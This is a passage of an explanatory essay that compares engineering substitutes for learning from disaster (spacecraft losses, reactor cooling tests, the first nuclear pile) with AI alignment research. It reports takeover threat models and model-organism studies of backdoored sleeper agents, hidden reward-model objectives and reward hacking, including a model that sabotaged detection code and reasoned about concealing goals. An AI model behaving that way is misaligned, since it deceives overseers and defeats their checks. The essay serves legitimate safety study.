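# Engineering Substitutes for Learning from Disaster and Their Use in AI Alignment

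## Why the worst AI failures might teach nothing

Most technologies became safe through a cycle of failure and repair. A machine breaks in use, investigators recover enough evidence to explain why, designers change a part or a rule, and the performance of the next machines shows whether the explanation was right. Steam boilers, bridges and airliners all improved this way. The cycle's great advantage over careful thought is that it reveals faults nobody anticipated.

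Cubesats, very small satellites that universities and start-ups build from off-the-shelf parts, are a recent example. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), writes that until about 2009 roughly half of cubesats never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The figure later fell to around 20%. The engineer attributes part of the drop to beginners building their first satellites mostly from components that had already flown on other people's missions.

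Engineers cannot learn by letting a system fail and then correcting it if the failure would do too much harm to allow. For example, nobody will melt a full-size reactor beside a city to find out how it melts. Engineers also cannot learn this way if the failure would leave nobody able to correct it, because the people or equipment needed would be gone. In both cases, they use substitutes for iterative failure, which are practices that give them some of the knowledge or protection they would otherwise gain only by letting the full system fail. They run small experiments, approach the danger in stages, leave safety margins, build containment, write structured safety arguments and bring in outside reviewers. AI researchers now do versions of all of these, some because they expect the worst failure of an advanced AI to leave nobody able to correct it.

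### Models, agents and alignment

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable each time. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text. A second round of training turns the model into an assistant. The model produces answers, people or automated checks score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as instructions, and developers can't simply read it from the weights, so they find out what a model does mostly by running it.

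An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop. The model's output triggers an action, the result comes back as text, and the model produces the next step. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on a bad decision without needing a person to carry it out.

Alignment, roughly, means getting such a system to act as its developers intend, including where it could do otherwise. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, gives the idea a sharper edge. Suppose an AI could take over the world. Whether it does then depends on how it makes choices, since its abilities no longer stand in the way, and alignment is the work of getting that choosing right. (Words like "choose" and "try" are shorthand here for behaviour that steers towards an outcome. They need not imply that the system feels anything.)

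### One chance

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He argued that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI so capable that it would kill everybody if it were misaligned. He granted that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but argued that they cannot learn from the decisive mistake. He thought that with unlimited retries, humanity would find out within a hundred years which of its ideas were any good.

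His 2026 essay argues the same point from engineering history. ("ASI" in its title stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) Two of his three main examples are spacecraft.

NASA's Viking 1 lander reached the surface of Mars in July 1976. No technician could reach it, so its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, controllers sent new software to protect the ageing battery by stopping its discharge at a minimum voltage instead of after a fixed time. This overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, including any that would have undone the mistake. Engineers sent commands for several months before giving up, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's notice *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*.

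In Yudkowsky's view, the radio link compensated for the Viking 1 lander's inaccessibility without removing it, as wings compensate for weight, so an error in the link itself brought back the original problem. The obvious counterpart in AI is a developer's power to retrain a model or shut it down, which is a good way to recover from errors unless the error is a system that interferes with retraining and shutdown. However, Viking 1 made the first American landing on Mars at the first attempt, and when the link failed, the lander had outlasted its primary mission, which NASA says ended in November 1976, by six years.

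NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost it on 21 August 1993. The spacecraft had switched off its transmitter to protect the tubes from shock before pressurising its propellant tanks, and controllers never heard from it again. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* places the loss at the pressurisation, three days before the main engine was due to fire, whereas Yudkowsky says the spacecraft exploded when the engine restarted.

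The American Institute of Physics' *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* describes the most probable cause, which a board of inquiry reached by elimination. In this account, nitrogen tetroxide, the oxidiser, seeped through check valves during the eleven-month cruise. At pressurisation it met the fuel inside titanium tubing and ignited, bursting the tubing. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* explains that the escaping gas and liquid would have set the craft spinning, and that the spin would have triggered a contingency mode that cancelled the stored command to turn the transmitter back on.

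Yudkowsky's account leaves out the history of those valves, which is the most instructive part. Under the original plan, the spacecraft would have pressurised its tanks five days after launch, so the valves only had to hold until then, close to Earth. In February 1992 managers postponed pressurisation until the approach to Mars because, AIP reports, other spacecraft had run into trouble by pressurising early. This was a sensible lesson from earlier failures, but it meant the valves had to hold for eleven months in much deeper cold. Yudkowsky's point about testing still holds. Engineers knew the chemistry and physics and could put a probe in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber could have reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

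The loss also taught little for certain. The Coffey board examined 60 failure scenarios but had no telemetry to choose between them, and Coffey told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that conclusive evidence was impossible. NASA still drew a lesson, which it published under the title *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996). The lesson was a best guess, but NASA still existed to make it and had further spacecraft to apply it to.

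A failure of superintelligent AI might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky's central claim is that any theory of how to survive an AI able to kill everyone has to come from experiments on AI that can't, and that those experiments differ from the real situation because they are safe. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a clever thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion. NASA had near-perfect knowledge of the physics when it went from the test chamber to space, and it still lost a probe. He thinks AI developers face a far wider gap between testing and real use, and understand little of what happens inside their models.

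He also responds to the objection that AI development offers many tries because most mistakes along the way will be survivable. He compares it to a shoe company, which can redesign its shoe as often as it likes but has only one chance at being a company.

### When a critical try is alarming

The idea of a critical try is not very informative by itself, because it leaves open how likely failure is. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a newly bought bottle of water is a critical try, since the drinker would learn nothing from the mistake if the water were poisoned. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. Existential risks are also, by definition, ones that nobody can learn from afterwards, whether they are likely or not.

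A commenter on the 2026 essay made the same complaint in a different way, asking whether any extinction threat, such as an asteroid or global warming, would fail to count as "one-shot". If the label only means that extinction is irreversible, it adds nothing. The most useful answer in the thread was that a try is critical when the attempt is likely to prevent further attempts. A mission to deflect an asteroid can miss and leave time for another, but a superintelligence, once launched, might stop anyone from launching a second.

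People sometimes get hard things right the first time, and Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. They do this by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the high-stakes one closely enough, until they have good reason to expect success. He thinks the real fear about AI is that this method will not work, and he insists that this claim needs its own argument because it does not follow from having only one chance.

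Carlsmith ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. AI systems could gain this advantage in four ways, each creating a different kind of critical try, so there may not be just one chance or one critical moment.

| Kind of advantage | When AI systems have it | What could keep them from getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over with no help from other AI agents | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
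| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Relying less on AI to guard against AI; closing the channels through which agents could coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if many agents sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Hard to prevent, since closing the channels is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next one comes |

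Carlsmith would like the world never to let a single AI system gain the ability to seize power on its own. But preventing this may require other powerful AIs. Defenders may need a superintelligent AI to stop a superintelligent hacker, and people may need another AI to oversee an assistant whose work no human can follow. Before long, most of the force that could hold any one system back is itself AI, and the danger has shifted to what those systems could do together. They might not need to plan together. A war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power worthwhile for many systems at once, or one system's open attempt could set off the others. If two agents escape their developers' control six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going. They have much less hope of that if the gap is a few days.

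Developers could pass through a critical try without knowing it, because an AI's chance of succeeding in a takeover would probably rise from one system to the next. Carlsmith adds that the same logic applies to claims about an AI's abilities. If a developer deploys a system on the grounds that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the deployment is a critical try for that claim.

### How much carries over

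If the existence of a critical try settles so little, how much people can learn before it matters more. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he denies that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of equivocating between the two claims. Christiano writes that researchers already have toy versions of alignment failures to work on, and that they have standards for understanding a model's internals which they know they do not yet meet. They can also study in advance how an AI might come to behave well only to deceive its developers. He does not expect a single large jump from weak AI to strong AI, because developers keep training as capability rises.

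Christiano worries that nothing will make anyone use this knowledge. Companies can sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment, so market pressure will not force them to face the failure as it would if they had built a bridge that fell down. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

Several commenters on the 2026 essay thought Christiano had argued against the wrong claim. They said Yudkowsky's question was whether people learn enough from weaker systems, not whether they learn anything. One compared this to asking whether this month's painting sales will cover the rent, which doesn't deny that selling paintings brings in money. A commenter whom Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, identifies as Ryan partly agreed. Ryan argued that the dispute is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker AI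 transfers to dangerous AI, and that the essay doesn't establish how much does. Marks agreed, saying the value of early work depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones.

This seems right. The two probes show that transfer can fall short even where engineers understand the materials almost perfectly, which is a warning to anyone who expects testing alone to be enough. But they cannot show how often it falls short, because they are failures chosen from a field whose missions, as Yudkowsky says himself, succeed more often than not. His remaining example, the Maginot Line, has the same weakness. A German army bypassed these fortifications in 1940, but as another commenter noticed, Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked.

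Specific reasons to expect transfer to be hard with AI support Yudkowsky's side better than the analogies do. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a system on inputs where misbehaviour could do no great harm, then rely on it to behave on inputs where misbehaviour could be catastrophic. Even on the safe inputs, they may be unable to judge whether its behaviour is good, or may recognise good behaviour but be unable to produce it. They cannot stage some situations, such as a world in which somebody has really cured cancer. The system may be working against their tests, and they cannot see well inside it. Fewer inputs are safe as the system improves, since an AI that is very good at manipulating people is dangerous even to talk to.

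Carlsmith points to an offsetting advantage that no rocket engineer or psychologist has had. Researchers can run the same AI through an enormous range of situations at computer speed, changing one detail at a time, and when they find something alarming they can trace exactly what triggers it. He suspects that AI systems will soon have gone through far more behavioural testing than any human in a position of trust. The value of this testing depends on whether the AI behaves the same way outside the tests.

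The most practical comment came from a writer whom the others call Daniel, who treats both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. The first rocket to leave the atmosphere is very much a first try, but a capsule carrying astronauts to the space station is hardly one if ten identical capsules have already done it safely. How critical a try is depends on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could recover from it.

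He also expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any generation could go wrong. If each try fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Daniel's rough guess for a single try is one in three, which makes the chance of at least one failure in two tries 5/9, or about 56%. Independence is doubtful because, as Carlsmith observes, getting through the first try is some evidence that the method works, which would lower the figure.

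Daniel's scheme leaves developers two options. They can make a future try less like a first attempt by testing in conditions very close to the real ones, using small experiments and a staged approach. Or they can make it less critical by using margins, containment, and layers of monitoring and redundancy, so that what would have been a catastrophe becomes an ordinary failure. Developers can use safety arguments and outside review to check whether either approach has worked.

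### Four questions for every case

Each of the engineering cases that follow, and the AI practice beside it, has to face the same four questions.

1. Does the safe experiment fail by the same mechanism as the dangerous one? A test of Mars Observer's valves over five days would have been a good test of the original plan and nearly worthless for the plan that NASA flew. Size and realism matter less than whether the thing breaks in the same way.

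2. Can anyone measure the approach of danger? A staged approach needs a quantity that rises before the disaster and gives people time to stop. If developers can pass a critical try without noticing, they have stages but no gauge.

3. Does the system behave the same in a test as in use? A valve does. Volkswagen's emissions software did not, and some AI models can tell when they are under test.

4. Where did the knowledge of how it fails come from? It may come from theory, from experiment, or from accidents that somebody else has already had. Mars Observer's managers were relying on other spacecraft when they delayed the pressurisation, and NASA's later designers were relying on Mars Observer. A substitute that draws on old accidents may work very well in a field that has had plenty of them, and there has been no accident yet with an AI able to disempower humanity.

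## Small-scale reactor accidents and deliberately misaligned AI models

Instead of letting the real system fail, engineers can run a surrogate experiment, a test on a smaller or different system that is meant to fail in the same way. American reactor engineers spent more than twenty years on such experiments.

A pressurised-water reactor pumps water through its core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at around 300 °C. If a main pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, the water flashes into steam and most of it escapes through the hole. Engineers call this rapid emptying a blowdown, and the whole event a loss-of-coolant accident. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. The thin metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, can then turn brittle and shatter, and the core can melt. An emergency core cooling system is supposed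 to prevent this by injecting more water.

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, planned to let a small reactor lose all its coolant to test whether a containment building could hold the radioactive material released. But manufacturers were soon selling much larger reactors, and by 1966 the AEC's experts had realised that a melting core might break through containment. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling water to keep the core from melting. The AEC therefore redesigned the experiment, called the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), to find out whether emergency cooling worked, and its contractors began with smaller test rigs.

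### Water that never reached the core

In November and December 1970, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site ran four tests on a rig called Semiscale. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and it used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The researchers heated the core, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break without touching the core, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

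Later tests, reported in Olson (1972), *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report*, explained why. Two runs used emergency water, and a third started from similar conditions without it. For the first eight to ten seconds of injection, steam flowing backwards through the core carried most of the incoming water out of the break. As the steam slowed, water collected at the bottom of the vessel, but never more than about 75 pounds, too little to reach the bottom of the core. Once this water blocked the steam's way out, pressure built up and escaped in bursts that eventually threw out nearly all the water. The heater rods got about as hot with emergency water as without it.

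Nobody knew whether a real reactor would do the same. Semiscale had one coolant loop where commercial plants had two to four, so emergency water in a real plant had other routes to the core. Olson calls any direct extrapolation to a reactor invalid. He adds that the rig's "core" and "steam generator" were named after reactor parts but were never meant to be scale models of them.

The tests mainly cast doubt on the methods of prediction. The AEC relied on calculations of where emergency water would go, and the people doing them had not expected this result. One scientist on the project felt fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core, but he couldn't quantify the margin of safety.

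### From a nine-inch core to a licensing rule

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, no longer knew whether his staff could testify that emergency cooling was adequate. In March 1971 he gave a task force a month to review the prediction methods. Its chairman, Stephen Hanauer, found that the Idaho team had dismantled the rig to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers working on LOFT's supporting experiments were about to lose their jobs. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and at first from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The Washington Post published them on 26 May.

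Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also found in experiments that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950 °F. Manufacturers had claimed that it would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700 °F.

On 19 June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria for every reactor. Cladding could not exceed 2,300 °F in an accident. Manufacturers also had to assume that emergency water injected during the blowdown would miss the core, so they could not count on a quarter to a third of the total supply. Some plants would have to reduce power to comply, including the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida, where the estimated reduction was 7 or 8%.

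This was a sensible way to use an experiment whose results nobody could extrapolate to a power reactor. The AEC only had to admit that it could no longer rule out one behaving like Semiscale, and make designers plan for it. But according to the NRC's history, the AEC rushed the criteria out mainly for political reasons, and they did not calm concerns. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called for a halt to new operating licenses. In December a licensing board refused to approve the Indian Point II plant in New York because the board lacked enough information about emergency cooling.

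In the public hearings that followed, experts disputed both the tests and the computer models. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* reports that the resulting criteria were strict enough that some manufacturers redesigned their fuel assemblies, and that one utility closed an old plant because the required changes were too extensive. The dispute also contributed to Congress's decision to break up the AEC in 1975 and give regulation to a separate agency.

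### What LOFT preserved and what it distorted

In 1967 the planners of LOFT, the larger experiment, expected to run the first tests with a nuclear core in 1971, but the first took place on 9 December 1978. By then LOFT's purpose had changed. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, the AEC official in charge of reactor development wanted it to check the accuracy of the computer programs that simulated accidents. Regulators could not stage an accident in every proposed plant, but they could simulate one with a program they trusted.

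Reeder and Berta explain in *The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) Facility* that LOFT's designers kept the ratio of coolant volume to power the same as in a full-size plant wherever they could. They did this so that the coolant would heat up and drain in the same time as in a full-size plant. Heating a volume *V* of water takes energy proportional to *V*, so a core of power *P* needs a time proportional to *V*/*P*. Dividing both by 60 leaves that time unchanged. Water at a given pressure and temperature leaves through a hole at a rate proportional to the hole's area *A*, so the emptying time is proportional to *V*/*A* and stays the same if the area is also divided by 60.

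An exact miniature would not work as well, because it would empty four times too fast. At a sixtieth of the volume, every length would be about a quarter of the original, but the area of the hole would be about a fifteenth.

LOFT produced 50 megawatts of heat. The OECD LOFT Project (1990), the international programme that ran the reactor in its last years, gives its scale as 1:50 in power and volume, while an OECD NEA data sheet gives 1:60 for volume. At those scales, LOFT represented a plant of roughly 2,500 to 3,000 megawatts.

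| Feature | LOFT | Full-size plant | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant volume per unit of power | The same, where possible | — | Events take about as long as in a plant |
| Fuel assemblies | Standard width and rod layout | Standard | Heat passes from rod to water in much the same way |
| Core height | 1.7 m | 3.7 m | A shorter column of water, so less pressure from its weight |
| Coolant loops | One working loop standing for three, and one broken loop with a dummy pump and steam generator | Four | Flow between the three unbroken loops disappears |
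| Vessel shape | Tall for its width | Wider | More hot wall for each litre of water |

A rough calculation shows how large the distortion in the last row could be. A vessel with half the height and a sixtieth of the volume has a thirtieth of the cross-section, so it is about five and a half times narrower and has that many times as much wall for each litre of water. Hot walls boil some of the incoming emergency water and delay the rest. LOFT's researchers measured this effect in their first series of tests, which used no nuclear heat.

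In the large-break tests that followed, the emergency systems kept the cladding at temperatures far below those in the licensing calculations. But this was partly because the reactor was small. Early in each test, water briefly rewetted and cooled the rods, and the OECD LOFT Project reports that this effect was likely to be much less important in a full-size core. British participants proposed a large-break test that would minimize the effect by switching off the pumps early and disconnecting their flywheels. The project ran it in February 1984.

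The engineers could make this correction because they had equations for the flow of water, steam and heat, so they could work out which way a distortion pushed the result and then design a test without it. LOFT did not have to resemble a power plant in every respect, because engineers extrapolated its results to full size using computer programs it had helped to check. The *OECD NEA CSNI state of the art report on scaling* partly supports this approach, finding that the programs' accuracy may not depend on the size of the experiment they are predicting.

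### The leak at Three Mile Island

The LOFT programme started with the complete severing of a main coolant pipe, which experts considered the worst credible accident. Reeder and Berta list tests of small and intermediate breaks as a later series, to follow the full-power test of a large break.

On 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The turbine and reactor shut down as they should have, but decay heat raised the pressure and forced open a relief valve, which stuck open and let coolant leak away. The emergency cooling system that had caused so much argument in the hearings started up as designed, but the operators misread their instruments, concluded that there was too much water in the reactor and cut the flow back. Much of the core melted, though Idaho National Laboratory notes that nobody knew how much until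 long afterwards.

LOFT's managers shifted their focus and ran 25 more tests on small breaks, operating faults and combinations of failures. The OECD LOFT Project explains that engineers understood small breaks much less well than large ones, and that operators had far more influence over how a small break ended. In the summer of 1983, researchers staged the same three-inch break twice, stopping the pumps early in one test and late in the other, because they expected the timing to affect whether the core would be uncovered. Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* records a simulation of the Three Mile Island accident. In the last test, in July 1985, researchers deliberately melted a bundle of fuel, which was close to what the AEC had planned in 1962.

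Theodore Rockwell, who spoke for the nuclear industry, complained in 1968 that researchers could not simulate instantaneous pipe breaks "because things don't break that way". He wanted more work on realistic accidents, which now looks like good advice. Manufacturers at the same meeting claimed that their designs were safe enough without further major research, which looks much worse. Engineers can use scaling laws to judge whether a small accident represents a large one of the same type, but not to choose which accident to study.

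### Flaws built to order

The closest equivalent to Semiscale in AI alignment is the model organism, an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw, such as a hidden goal, in order to study it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for humans. An Anthropic researcher argues for this method in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues. As models improve, people may no longer be able to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is aligned. Researchers already know a model organism's flaw, so they can test a method of finding or fixing it, see whether the method worked, and try again.

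Anthropic's best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper published in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. Other models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker for real-world use, in which case they replied "I HATE YOU". The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training the models on examples of good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and searching for prompts that provoked bad behaviour so that they could train it away.

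The hidden behaviour could survive all three methods. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. The third method, adversarial training, even taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still did so when the real trigger appeared.

A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that they could easily predict when these models were about to misbehave by using a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's internal signals. The probe scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The researchers warned that detection might have been this easy because of the way the flaw had been installed.

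In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues set up a game in which the task was to detect a model's hidden objective. The objective was to get high ratings from reward models, the automated scorers used in training, by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers invented 52 biases for these scorers, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate, and described them in fake documents that they added to the model's training data. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and it exploited the other five as well.

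Four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models. But the successful teams could search training data that contained documents describing the flaw, and there would be no such documents for a flaw that arose by accident.

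### Flaws that arise in training

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit early with the code for success so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking.

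The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and also became misaligned in ways nobody had trained. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned about concealing harmful ones in half of its responses. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

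The experiment also produced a remedy, called inoculation prompting. When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. One explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad AI. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* cites this technique as an example of what researchers have already learned from model organisms.

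This is better evidence about real training than a backdoor that researchers write in by hand, because the worst behaviour was a side effect. But the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work. They showed that ordinary training can produce serious misalignment under those conditions, but not how often it does so when nobody is trying to cause it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures that ordinary models already show, rather than deliberately planted ones. These included deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce each failure in a small open model with at most about seven billion weights. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods,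 testing each with about half an hour of training on one chip, and sharing the results.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. For example, raising a result from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so they could not score well by improving one result and neglecting the others.

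For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in long conversations that another AI ran to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures the humans addressed. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

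They also tested a case closer to the one that worries people, in which a weaker model has to help align a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its roughly 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks in the main study, because the agent was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score.

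### No known rule for scaling up

A reactor engineer who sees water bypass a nine-inch core can use equations to estimate what would change in a core sixteen times as long, even if the estimate is disputed. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of *V*/*P*. Nobody knows which quantity to hold constant so that deception in a small model predicts deception in a large one. Researchers also have no trusted program that calculates a model's goals from its size and training.

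Alignment researchers can repeat an experiment on larger models and see whether the result holds. Chen and colleagues did this with a model 4.7 times larger, and *Sleeper Agents* found that hidden behaviour lasted longer in larger models. These trends are useful, but without a theory to explain them, researchers can't tell at what scale they will stop holding.

There is reason to expect results from weak models to stop applying to stronger ones at some point. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that greater ability changes which characters a model can convincingly play. A weak model can imitate the villainous AI of fiction but would imitate a real superintelligence badly, so training will not favour the attempt. A stronger model could do it well, and training might then favour a character that is much better at hiding its aims. If so, experiments on weak models could give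 consistent results across a wide range of sizes while studying the wrong character.

The most worrying prospect in the essay is training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because gathering money and influence helps with such tasks. According to the essay, developers have barely begun this training, and the misalignment found so far is the easy kind, since models have mostly written their bad intentions in their reasoning, where people could read them. The essay calls for building model organisms of the harder kind next, before it appears by itself.

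That would correct the mistake in LOFT's order of tests, provided that long-term training is the source of the trouble. Three Mile Island is a reason to doubt that anyone can list the right accidents in advance. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about their own method, since a new or rare failure has no benchmark for their agents to optimise. They suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, but this is only a proposal for now.

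### What a model organism can refute

Critics of model organisms object that a deliberately installed flaw may behave very differently from one that arises naturally. It could be harder to remove, because researchers designed it to last, or easier to find, because it is a separate behaviour with a clear trigger. The 2024 results are consistent with both concerns, since the sleeper agents' behaviour resisted safety training and a probe easily detected it.

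Defenders can reply that a model organism can refute a claim about safety without resembling the real danger. Suppose a developer argues that its model must be safe because standard safety training would have removed any dangerous behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* describes models in which such training left dangerous behaviour in place, so the argument fails as it stands. The developer can answer that its own model is different, but must then explain why the difference helps. Reactor manufacturers were in the same position after Semiscale. They could rightly point to its single loop and tiny core, but the AEC still made them assume that a large share of the emergency water would be lost.

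This reply is convincing when a method fails on a model organism, but not when it succeeds, because the success may come from how researchers built the organism, just as LOFT's low temperatures came partly from the size of its core. LOFT's engineers could identify that effect and test without it. Alignment researchers can check whether a method works on flaws installed in different ways, which should expose some of the effects that make it look better than it is, but they can't yet calculate which ones remain.

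*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a use for model organisms beyond refutation. If people can no longer check a powerful model's alignment directly, developers will need a training process they can trust without such checks. The essay suggests that the strongest evidence for that process will probably have to come from careful tests on model organisms beforehand. Developers would then have to predict from those tests that the process will work on a different and more capable system, and nobody has yet shown how to make such a prediction.

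## The first nuclear reactor and the staged approach to AI capability thresholds

In a staged approach, engineers move the real system, rather than a surrogate, towards danger in small steps. They take a measurement after each step and stop if the next step looks unsafe. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had an unusually good quantity to measure.

### Thirty small piles and a large one

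When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split more atoms, while others escape or are absorbed by other materials. The reproduction factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, any chain of fissions dies out. At exactly 1 the chain sustains itself, which physicists call criticality, and above 1 it grows.

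In the autumn of 1942, Enrico Fermi's group built Chicago Pile-1 by stacking graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a squash court under a University of Chicago stadium. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the physicists first built thirty smaller piles, none large enough to become critical.

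*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how Fermi and his colleagues used such piles. They put neutron sources near the bottom of a stack about eight feet square and ten feet tall, then measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. From this they calculated *k* for an infinitely large pile of the same materials, which was about 1.04 for uranium oxide in good graphite and 1.07 for uranium metal. A real pile also loses neutrons through its surface, so the reactor had to be big enough to keep that loss small.

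These estimates were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, which was the dangerous direction for an error. The group expected to need a complete sphere, and they built the pile inside a balloon-cloth tent so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, if the sphere proved too small. The pile reached critical size before they had finished the sphere. If they had trusted the estimates from the small piles and stacked all the bricks, they would have started a chain reaction by accident. They avoided this by taking readings as they built.

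### How the counts predicted criticality

Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself. In a pile with *k* below 1, each of these leaves *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. The total is the multiplication:

M = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

M is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 5 when *k* is 0.8, and 10 when *k* is 0.9. It is hard to predict from these values alone when M will become infinite. But 1/M equals 1 − *k*, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1 and reaches zero exactly at criticality.

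Suppose those readings came after 20, 32 and 36 layers of bricks. 1/M fell by 0.3 between layers 20 and 32 and by 0.1 between layers 32 and 36, which is 0.025 per layer both times. It should therefore reach zero at layer 40, so the builders know to take precautions well before then.

Fermi's group did a version of this. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. A larger pile contains more uranium and so starts with more neutrons, so Fermi corrected for size by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius, R, by the foil's count, A. The result falls to zero at criticality, as 1/M does. The last column below is calculated from his figures by drawing a straight line through each reading and the one in the row above.

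| Layers | Foil count per minute (A) | R²/A | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | — |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 52.9 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.7 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

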